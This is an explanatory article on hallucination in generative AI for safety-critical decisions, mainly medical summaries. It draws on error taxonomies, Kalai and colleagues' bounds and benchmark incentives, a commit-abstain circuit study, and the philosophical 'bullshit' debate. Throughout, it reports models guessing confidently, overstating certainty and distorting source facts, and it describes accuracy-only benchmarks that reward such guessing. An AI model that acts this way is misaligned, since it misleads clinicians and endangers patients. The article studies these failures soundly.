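# Plausible but wrong output from generative AI in safety-critical decisions

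## What a plausible error is and what makes a decision safety-critical

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Its best-known form is the large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hospitals already use these models to write and condense medical notes, and defence companies want to use them in weapons. Most of the text they produce is good, but some is wrong, and the wrong passages tend to read like the right ones. A *plausible error* is an output that is false, distorted or incomplete but has the form and tone of a correct one. The usual technical term is *hallucination*, meaning a confident statement that is false or that the model's source does not support.

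In an invented example, a hospital doctor writes in the notes of a patient taking amoxicillin, a common antibiotic: "Rash on day three of amoxicillin. Possible drug reaction; viral rash not excluded. Refer for allergy testing." A language model then summarizes the notes for the patient's family doctor and includes the line "Drug allergy: amoxicillin". The line is short and grammatical, appears where doctors look for allergies, and names a drug the patient took, but nobody had established an allergy.

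### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the summary so far ends with the word "Drug". The model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, how probable it is that this token comes next, given all the text before it: the instruction, the doctor's notes and the summary up to that point. It might give "allergy" a probability of 0.5 and "reaction" 0.4, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest (the figures are made up). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, where the upright bar means "given":

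P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Every factor relates a token to the tokens before it. None of them refers to the patient.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. A second round of training then rewards the outputs developers want. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems, but they also write those steps token by token.

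None of this makes the output unreliable as a rule. Predicting medical text well takes a great deal of medical knowledge, and a token that fits the doctor's notes will usually be more probable than one that contradicts them. Still, the procedure secures accuracy only indirectly, so far as true continuations are also the probable ones. Britain's medicines regulator, in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, describes the output of such systems as plausible-sounding, with no guarantee that it is factually accurate. (Why training leaves some false statements highly probable is a statistical question, and whether the result deserves the philosophers' term "bullshit" is a disputed one.)

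Fluency and accuracy are therefore separate properties that researchers can measure separately. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 hospital documents and used a rule-based program to mark 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of" showed how sure the doctor was of a finding. Three language models then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. They did each task twice, once with a basic instruction and once with an explicit instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain. A hospital that tracked only a standard automatic score of how closely two texts resemble each other would hardly have noticed a difference between the conditions, because the score was around 82% in all of them. But among the findings that remained in the new text, the share that kept their original degree of certainty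 ranged from 34% in the worst condition to 63% in the best.

Random choice among tokens does not explain the result, because the researchers had set the models to take the most probable token every time.

### Four kinds of plausible error

| Kind | What the model does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Adds something with no basis in the source | "Facial swelling after amoxicillin", when nobody recorded any swelling |
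| Distortion | Changes something that the source contains | "Reaction" becomes "allergy" |
| Omission | Leaves out something that the reader needs | The possible viral rash and the referral for testing disappear |
| Unjustified certainty | States as settled what the source leaves open | "Possible" disappears |

The line "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" contains three of the four kinds of error. The missing one is invention, which is what most people think of when they hear that AI "makes things up".

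Generative AI does invent information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of programs that turn a recorded consultation into a medical note, warns of plausible diagnoses and symptoms that nobody had discussed. But *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) traced most failures to subtle distortions and over-interpretations, and found outright invention less common.

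Distortion is harder to spot because a reader who checks the source finds something related there. A summary might list an allergy, for example, where the source records only a "drug reaction". That term also covers ordinary side effects, whereas an allergy is a response of the immune system, and doctors treat the two differently. In the extreme case, the output contradicts the source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of consultations. Of the 191 sentences without support in the transcript, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact. Another 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated, as a summary would if it attributed a rash to an antibiotic without support in the source.

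Omission needs a more careful definition, since every summary leaves most things out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts an omission as an error only when the missing information was in the reference text and was needed for safe, effective care. Under a test like this, leaving out the referral is an error, but leaving out the description of the patient's breakfast is not. Omissions made up about 76% of all errors in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a test of five scribe products on simulated consultations. They can also do as much damage as a fabrication. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* gives the example of a missing contraindication, a reason why a patient must not have a certain treatment.

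Du and colleagues set out to count errors of unjustified certainty. Under the bare instruction, roughly two in five of the surviving findings came out as definite statements, while shifts towards more caution stayed at about 2% or below. About a third of the marked phrases were plain denials such as "no evidence of", so the count includes more than dropped uses of "possible", and human reviewers found the program's markings correct only 82% of the time. The models were also small or mid-sized, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. Even with these limits, the lean towards certainty is striking. When the researchers directly asked one of the three models to classify how certain a phrase was, it got 78% right, so it largely had the skill but did not apply it while summarising.

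*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. Researchers substituted terms in X-ray and scan reports and checked whether the summaries changed to match. The two models missed about 8% and 12% of changes to the name of a disease, but about 20% of changes to words expressing confidence. They missed more than half of the changes involving the word "suspicious", though each model was tested on only 46 such cases.

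Certainty can be unjustified even when the claim is true. If tests later confirm that the patient is allergic to amoxicillin, the summary was still wrong when the model wrote it, because the notes supported only a possible allergy. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out more generally that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds. They distinguish how well the evidence supports a claim from how bad the consequences of relying on it would be.

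Researchers disagree about which errors count as "hallucinations". Asgari and colleagues separate omissions from hallucinations, the scoping review lists omission as a type of hallucination, and *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses seven categories, including faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure quite different kinds of error.

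### Safety-critical decisions, hazards and risk

Whether such an error endangers anyone depends on what people use the text for. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) calls a system safety-critical if it can lead, directly or indirectly, to injury or death. A *safety-critical decision* is likewise one that can lead, directly or indirectly, to injury or death if it is wrong. Choosing an antibiotic for a patient with a severe infection is clearly safety-critical. So is deciding which failures of a braking system to guard against, although the injury may happen years later and to a stranger.

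Without the word "indirectly", the definition would exclude nearly everything a language model writes, because text does not injure anyone directly. But the word also means that the definition could cover almost any decision, if the chain of events is long enough. Safety engineers deal with this by grading, for which they use two further terms.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Its examples include electricity, heat and incorrect information. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide to the standard from the Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that the last example confuses people because wrong information can harm someone only as one link in a chain of causes. In the antibiotic case, the false allergy entry can sit in the record for years without effect. It becomes dangerous when the patient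 needs the drug and a prescriber opens the record.

*Risk* is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Cummings uses the term in this sense, and so does the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. Both parts matter, as the figures from Asgari and colleagues show. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Of the hallucinated sentences, 44% were major, against 17% of the omissions, so a single hallucination was the more dangerous thing to find in a note. But omissions were so much more frequent that they produced 286 major errors in all, against 84 from hallucinations. (All the researchers worked at the time for Tortus AI, which was developing the note-writing software they tested.)

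The same error can also be more or less severe depending on the setting. A false entry of "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" is nearly harmless in a spreadsheet that a researcher uses to count rashes, but on an emergency ward it can lead a doctor to avoid the best available drug.

### Faults that anyone can see

Computers failed in hospitals long before language models arrived, and staff have ways of coping. If the screen goes blank, the doctor knows at once that the summary is missing and turns to the original notes or phones the ward. If a monitor shows a heart rate of 4,000, nobody believes it, and a simple range check can reject the number before anyone reads it. Such faults can still kill, for instance when the screen goes blank during an emergency, but they are easy to notice, which prompts staff or software to respond.

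NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists output errors alongside system unavailability and loss of data as technical risks. That grouping is reasonable for planning, but in use an output error differs from those failures because nothing prompts the reader to look for it. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient at home whose systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual figures, reached 177, well above the study's alarm threshold of 140. The model's summary for that day read, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." A nurse would have questioned a pressure of 1,770, but this sentence gave no reason to check the readings. According to the study, the usual automatic scores could have passed it too.

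A long-established engineering method accounts for this difference. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and score each for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how easily someone would detect it. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to summaries written by a language model, with 14 types of failure and a five-point scale for each score. A blank page and a false allergy entry might score alike on frequency and severity, but their detection scores would be far apart.

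### From error to harm

Between a wrong sentence and an injured patient lie four steps, and harm requires all of them.

First, the model produces the error. This step depends mainly on the model, but also on the people who choose it, write its instructions and supply its source material. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the stricter instruction alone raised the share of findings with their certainty intact by 7 to 19 percentage points. Bad input can also cause errors. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative case in which a patient's medication history is incomplete and a pill bottle from elsewhere indicates a daily dose of methotrexate. The model accepts the daily dose, although methotrexate is dangerous when a patient on a weekly dose takes it every day.

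The error then passes the checks, which may be done by software, such as a program that compares the summary with the notes, or by a person, such as the doctor who signs the summary. Procedure determines which checks exist and how much time staff have for them, but the model's fluent wording also makes the error harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues warn that users trust incorrect outputs because the outputs sound fluent and confident. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the wider tendency to rely too much on automated output.

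In the third step, someone acts on the error. A year after the rash, the patient arrives at a hospital with a serious infection, and the prescriber sees the allergy entry and picks a less effective drug. The entry is now an *undetected error*, one that has passed every check and that someone has acted on. People normally take this step, unless a system can act on its own output, for example by placing the order itself. In that case, the decision that matters is the earlier one to give the system that power.

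Finally, nobody prevents the harm in time. A pharmacist might ask the patient what actually happened, or find the allergy test result. The doctor might see that the infection is not improving and change the drug. Whether someone steps in depends on people and procedures, and on how fast the harm develops. There are days to reconsider the treatment for a mild throat infection, but perhaps only hours for blood poisoning.

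Mui and colleagues trace the whole path of a failure, from what went into the model to how someone discovered the failure, rather than choosing between blaming the machine and blaming the clinician. They assign a remedy wherever one would work. For the methotrexate case they propose three remedies that don't require a better language model: a fixed software rule that checks how often the patient is to take the drug, a second look at the medication history, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk repeat prescriptions.

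## How language models come to produce confident errors

Some plausible errors come from mistakes and half-truths in the training text, which models repeat. But researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology have proved that, under fairly general conditions, even a model trained only on true text will produce falsehoods. They first set out the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

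"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model lacked the fact and answered anyway. The paper traces these two failures to the two rounds of training: *pretraining* on text, which produces a *base model*, and *post-training*, in which developers reward the outputs they want, often those that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

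### Generating statements and classifying them

The proof for pretraining links producing valid statements to sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Statisticians know a good deal about when such sorting must go wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to sort statements this way, and that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject. Call the set of valid ones V and the set of errors E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now build a test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. To sort an item, look up the probability that the language model gives it. Above 1/|E|, the verdict is "valid"; otherwise it is "error". Then:

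g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- g is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- m is the share of the test that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between their total probability in the model and their total share of the training text.

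The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. An error that the model wrongly accepts as valid makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but it must have a probability above 1/|E| to be accepted, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid statements because it gives them low probability. Valid statements make up half the test, so the rejected ones have twice the share of the training text that they have of the test. A well-calibrated model assigns about that much probability in total to the statements it rates as unlikely. Little of this probability can go to valid statements, since there are only |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest goes to errors.

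Suppose a model is asked for a birthday that is not in its training data, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date gets 1/365 and "I don't know" gets zero. These are all below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every response, including the two valid ones. Valid responses make up half the test, so m is 0.5. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

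The inequality holds for every language model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model's high-rated statements had too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, and a training procedure that can make this adjustment will do so.

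### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work one out from a person's name. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive an approximate minimum error rate from the *singleton rate*. A *singleton* is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

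Facts that appear only once in the training text are a clue to how many facts the model never saw, even though it may well have learned the ones it saw once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, a good estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species is 20 in 100. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a body of text, it probably leaves out many more.

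The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18%. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, which leaves little room for a stronger bound. Later experiments by Miao and Kearns, they report, largely corroborate the relationship.

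All this assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other. Medical facts usually are not. Similar drugs often have similar doses, for example, and a model can use that pattern. A side effect described in a single case report is more like a person's birthday, which a model cannot infer from other facts.

The singleton rate does not explain every error either. Publications are often mentioned on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is a clearer case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes text as tokens rather than letters, which is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that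 spells the word out first, answers correctly.

The false entry "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" seems to be the same kind of error as the letter-counting mistake. The doctor's notes contained everything the model needed, so a gap in its training cannot explain the false entry.

### Why guessing survives further training

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" rather than guess, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues accept that many techniques reduce hallucination and rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to how developers compare models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests behind published rankings, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

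If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday guess with one chance in 365. Students fill in every blank for the same reason when an exam does not penalise wrong answers.

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

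| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The mathematics establishes that the incentive exists, and the survey of benchmarks shows how common it is. How much of today's guessing it causes is another matter. Settling that would take otherwise identical models trained against different scoring rules, and the paper has no such experiment. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, whatever public rankings do. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

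### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy on offer is an old one from school exams: take points away for mistakes. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering pays only when p is greater than t.

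At a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. It loses 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. With the 9-point penalty, a model with 80% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong load limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than a slip in homework help. They propose *open-rubric* evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question. The model can then make its best guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Under the usual closed rubric, the penalty appears only in the scoring, so the model has to answer without knowing it.

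The researchers tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They used a simple safeguard in which a model answers a question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. Each cell of the table gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Usual accuracy score | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
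| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's result on the usual score but raises it when the rule is stated. The middle column slightly favors the safeguard, because with no penalty the researchers replaced abstention with a step that picks the better of the two answers. The experiment shows which techniques look good on a test, not whether training on open rubrics would make a model more honest with users, who rarely state a confidence threshold.

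The results at higher penalties are more worrying for safety-critical work. With a penalty of 3 or 9 in the instructions and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but far too little.

Some rankings have begun to take guessing into account. In the October version of its main index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a weight of 10% to accuracy on factual questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A more specialised index from the firm includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, and adds an option to decline to answer.

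### A circuit for committing or abstaining

Researchers have also looked inside the models for the point at which they guess. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten fairly small models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi). The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The researchers gave them both answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that lacks the passage needed to answer them.

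The researchers looked at the scores each model gave to candidates for its first token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about which questions they could not answer. On average, they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

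To locate the decision to answer or abstain, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of a model's working parts and observed which dials helped separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2% of the parts did. Those that push towards an answer tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstention act later, often too weakly to overcome the push towards answering. Moderately turning up the abstaining parts cut wrongful answering from about 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions but raised wrongful abstention from 32% to about 42% of answerable ones, so this crude adjustment mostly replaces one kind of error with the other.

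Reading the circuit's parts worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program on the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own leaning toward answering or abstaining, and wrongful abstention fell from 32% to 13%. A program trained on an equal number of randomly chosen parts did no better than the model itself. The best existing detector, which reads far more of the model's activity, was right 79% of the time.

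So at least some confident errors occur even though the model contains information it could use to recognize that it should abstain. That fits the idea that training rewards guessing, but the study did not examine how the circuit arose. It also covered only unanswerable questions, and models may fail differently when a correct answer exists, such as when they give the wrong dose. The researchers replicated the gains on two models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the leading commercial systems.

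### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination mathematically inevitable. One of their proofs uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of infinite sets. They number all possible language models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number. Model 0 is therefore wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and every model is wrong at least once.

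Another of their proofs concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, adding a table of the correct answers for those cases would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

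In both proofs, any output that differs from the truth is a hallucination, and in the halting proof the model must answer yes or no. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system can always abstain. A database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their lower bound allows such a system. If the model in the birthday example always says "I don't know", δ rises to 1 and the bound drops below zero.

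Mohsin and colleagues have shown that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. Kalai and colleagues have shown that a well-calibrated base model must produce errors where facts are arbitrary, but that a system can avoid these errors by giving up calibration and coverage. These results are compatible, and they look opposed only because Mohsin and colleagues use the word "hallucination" broadly.

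The reply that models can abstain is the more useful of the two for hospitals and engineers, because a wrong dose and a refusal to give one have very different consequences. But the database with a calculator is hardly a language model. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Measurement is needed to determine how much usefulness a model must lose for its errors to become rare.

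### How often leading models guess

The AA-Omniscience test provides such measurements. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and engineering. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. An October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

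The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly. Its denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate is quite different from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

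In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. So GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor, although only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

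The firm's published scores for four models allow a comparison with the share of all questions each model answered wrongly. The last column, Opus's accuracy and Fable's guessing rate are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
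| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable guesses more readily than Opus when it cannot answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it knows more. A model can also have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Google has released two Gemini models that seldom guess, which is evidence against the idea that accuracy rankings force developers to build models that do.

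The test measures recall of facts, so it gives little guidance on how faithfully a model will summarise a patient's notes or how it will perform when it can look things up. For questions answered from memory, the scoring rule shows how the choice of model depends on the stakes. With no penalty for mistakes, Fable beats Carbon by 79 points to 58. With a penalty of 3, the two are about level. With a penalty of 9, Fable falls well below zero and Carbon stays above it. Telling a model about the penalty might make it guess less, but in the SimpleQA experiment such instructions did not reduce guessing nearly enough.

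## Whether language models are indifferent to truth

A person who made up a birthday rather than admit not knowing it would seem not to care whether the answer was right. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, philosophers have argued over whether language models are also indifferent to truth. The answer affects how much to trust an output that looks correct but hasn't been checked.

### The liar and the bullshitter

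The debate starts from *On bullshit*, an essay that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt first published in 1986. Frankfurt (1988) remarked that most people feel confident of recognising bullshit, although nobody had a theory of it. His own theory is that bullshitters do not attend to the truth, whereas liars have to, because they try to lead other people away from what they believe is true. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote the central passage, where Frankfurt writes of the bullshitter that "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him".

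The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The town may instead have been lucky in its natural resources, but the politician neither knows nor cares, so long as the audience thinks the remark is sincere. Frankfurt thought this indifference to truth was a greater threat to the truth than lying, because a liar recognises the truth and works against it.

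Frankfurt was less clear about whether bullshit requires deception. He wrote that bullshitters always misrepresent what they are up to, but some of his examples don't fit. He counted advertising as a classic case, including cigarette adverts that link smoking with the bravery of cowboys, but advertisers hardly expect anyone to think they believe in that link. Whether deception is required matters when judging machines because it is much easier to show that a program lacks concern for truth than that it intends to deceive.

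### The case that ChatGPT produces bullshit

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Their reasons were that ChatGPT works by predicting the next token, which favours true statements only indirectly, and that its makers set out to produce text that passes for human writing.

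Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject the two obvious names for the model's false statements, "lies" and "hallucinations". On the usual definition, to lie is to say something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it, and they see strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has any beliefs. They explain their objection to "hallucination" with Macbeth's dagger in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Macbeth's eyesight normally connects him to the world, but it fails when he sees the dagger. A language model has no such connection, and it produces false statements by the same process as true ones, so its false statements are not malfunctions.

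They argue that the word also suggests the wrong fix, which is to reconnect the model to real sources. When they wrote, linking ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha had helped only moderately. The model could send the software the wrong query or misread the answer, because it produced both the query and its report of the answer by predicting text.

That leaves bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is *hard bullshit* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and *soft bullshit* otherwise. Their main argument is that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, so its output is at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design indicates that they concern sounding convincing, not conveying truths.

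By this reasoning a rock is also indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences. Its designers made those sentences sound like the statements of someone who means them. ChatGPT also differs from a pen or a dictionary, which can help a bullshitter but doesn't produce statements of its own.

The conclusion also covers true outputs, because the definition depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth, not on whether the statement is true. A student bluffing through a seminar will sometimes be right, and good bluffing usually contains some truth. In the hospital example, "Rash on day three of amoxicillin" would be as much bullshit as "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" if a model had written both.

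The three philosophers suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit. Its developers refined it through a process like artificial selection, and according to some theories of mind, selection can give a system goals or even intentions. ChatGPT's goal would be to seem like a normal conversation partner, which misleads people about what it is.

Both halves of the argument by cases can be challenged. One derives indifference to truth merely from a lack of intentions. The other relies on a claim about developers' training goals, which can change.

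### Whether a program can be indifferent

Several critics reply that only an agent can be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* compares the charge to accusing a mathematical function of indifference to its own output. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that a bullshitter's indifference is a fault because he understands the difference between true and false and could speak truthfully if he wished. A language model, on this view, has no concept of truth to disregard.

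Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, adds that indifference to truth is not enough to make something bullshit. An actor rehearsing a play does not care whether the lines are true, but is not bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter neglects the truth in pursuit of some other aim, and a chatbot has no aims of its own.

Pantsar and Fabry find the same problem in the definitions, since even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda and ChatGPT has none. They also say the argument for hard bullshit does not show that ChatGPT itself has intentions. People may find it useful to describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions, but that does not give it any. If the intentions belong to OpenAI's developers, the claim is about the developers, and nobody has shown that they set out to deceive users about what the program does.

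*The Polite Liar* (2025) offers a way around the objection by treating bullshit as a way of producing statements that requires no mental state. Any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". This gives up the idea that the model has an attitude, but keeps the part of Frankfurt's account that matters to someone reading a medical summary. The dispute then becomes about what training rewards.

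It also allows for differences between models, which a judgment about token prediction in general does not. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* describes an informal comparison in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, both token predictors, dealt with mistakes differently. When asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was Roman, while DeepSeek tended to build a fluent answer on the false premise. When the tester corrected a date, ChatGPT more often carried the correction through the rest of its explanation. The tester published no scores, and both companies have since released newer models, so the comparison does not show which is better now.

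### Fisher's guardrails

Fisher accepts that models may lack minds and takes the agency objection further than most. Wind in the trees can make the sound "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If models are not speakers either, they cannot be indifferent to what they say.

She solves this by defining bullshitting by a fact about the system instead of the speaker's attitude. *Mindless bullshitting* is answering a factual question with a statement without assessing whether the statement is true. Responding to a request for a short story does not count, because nobody expects a true answer. Plain next-word prediction includes no such assessment, so models bullshit by default, but developers can change this by building an assessment in.

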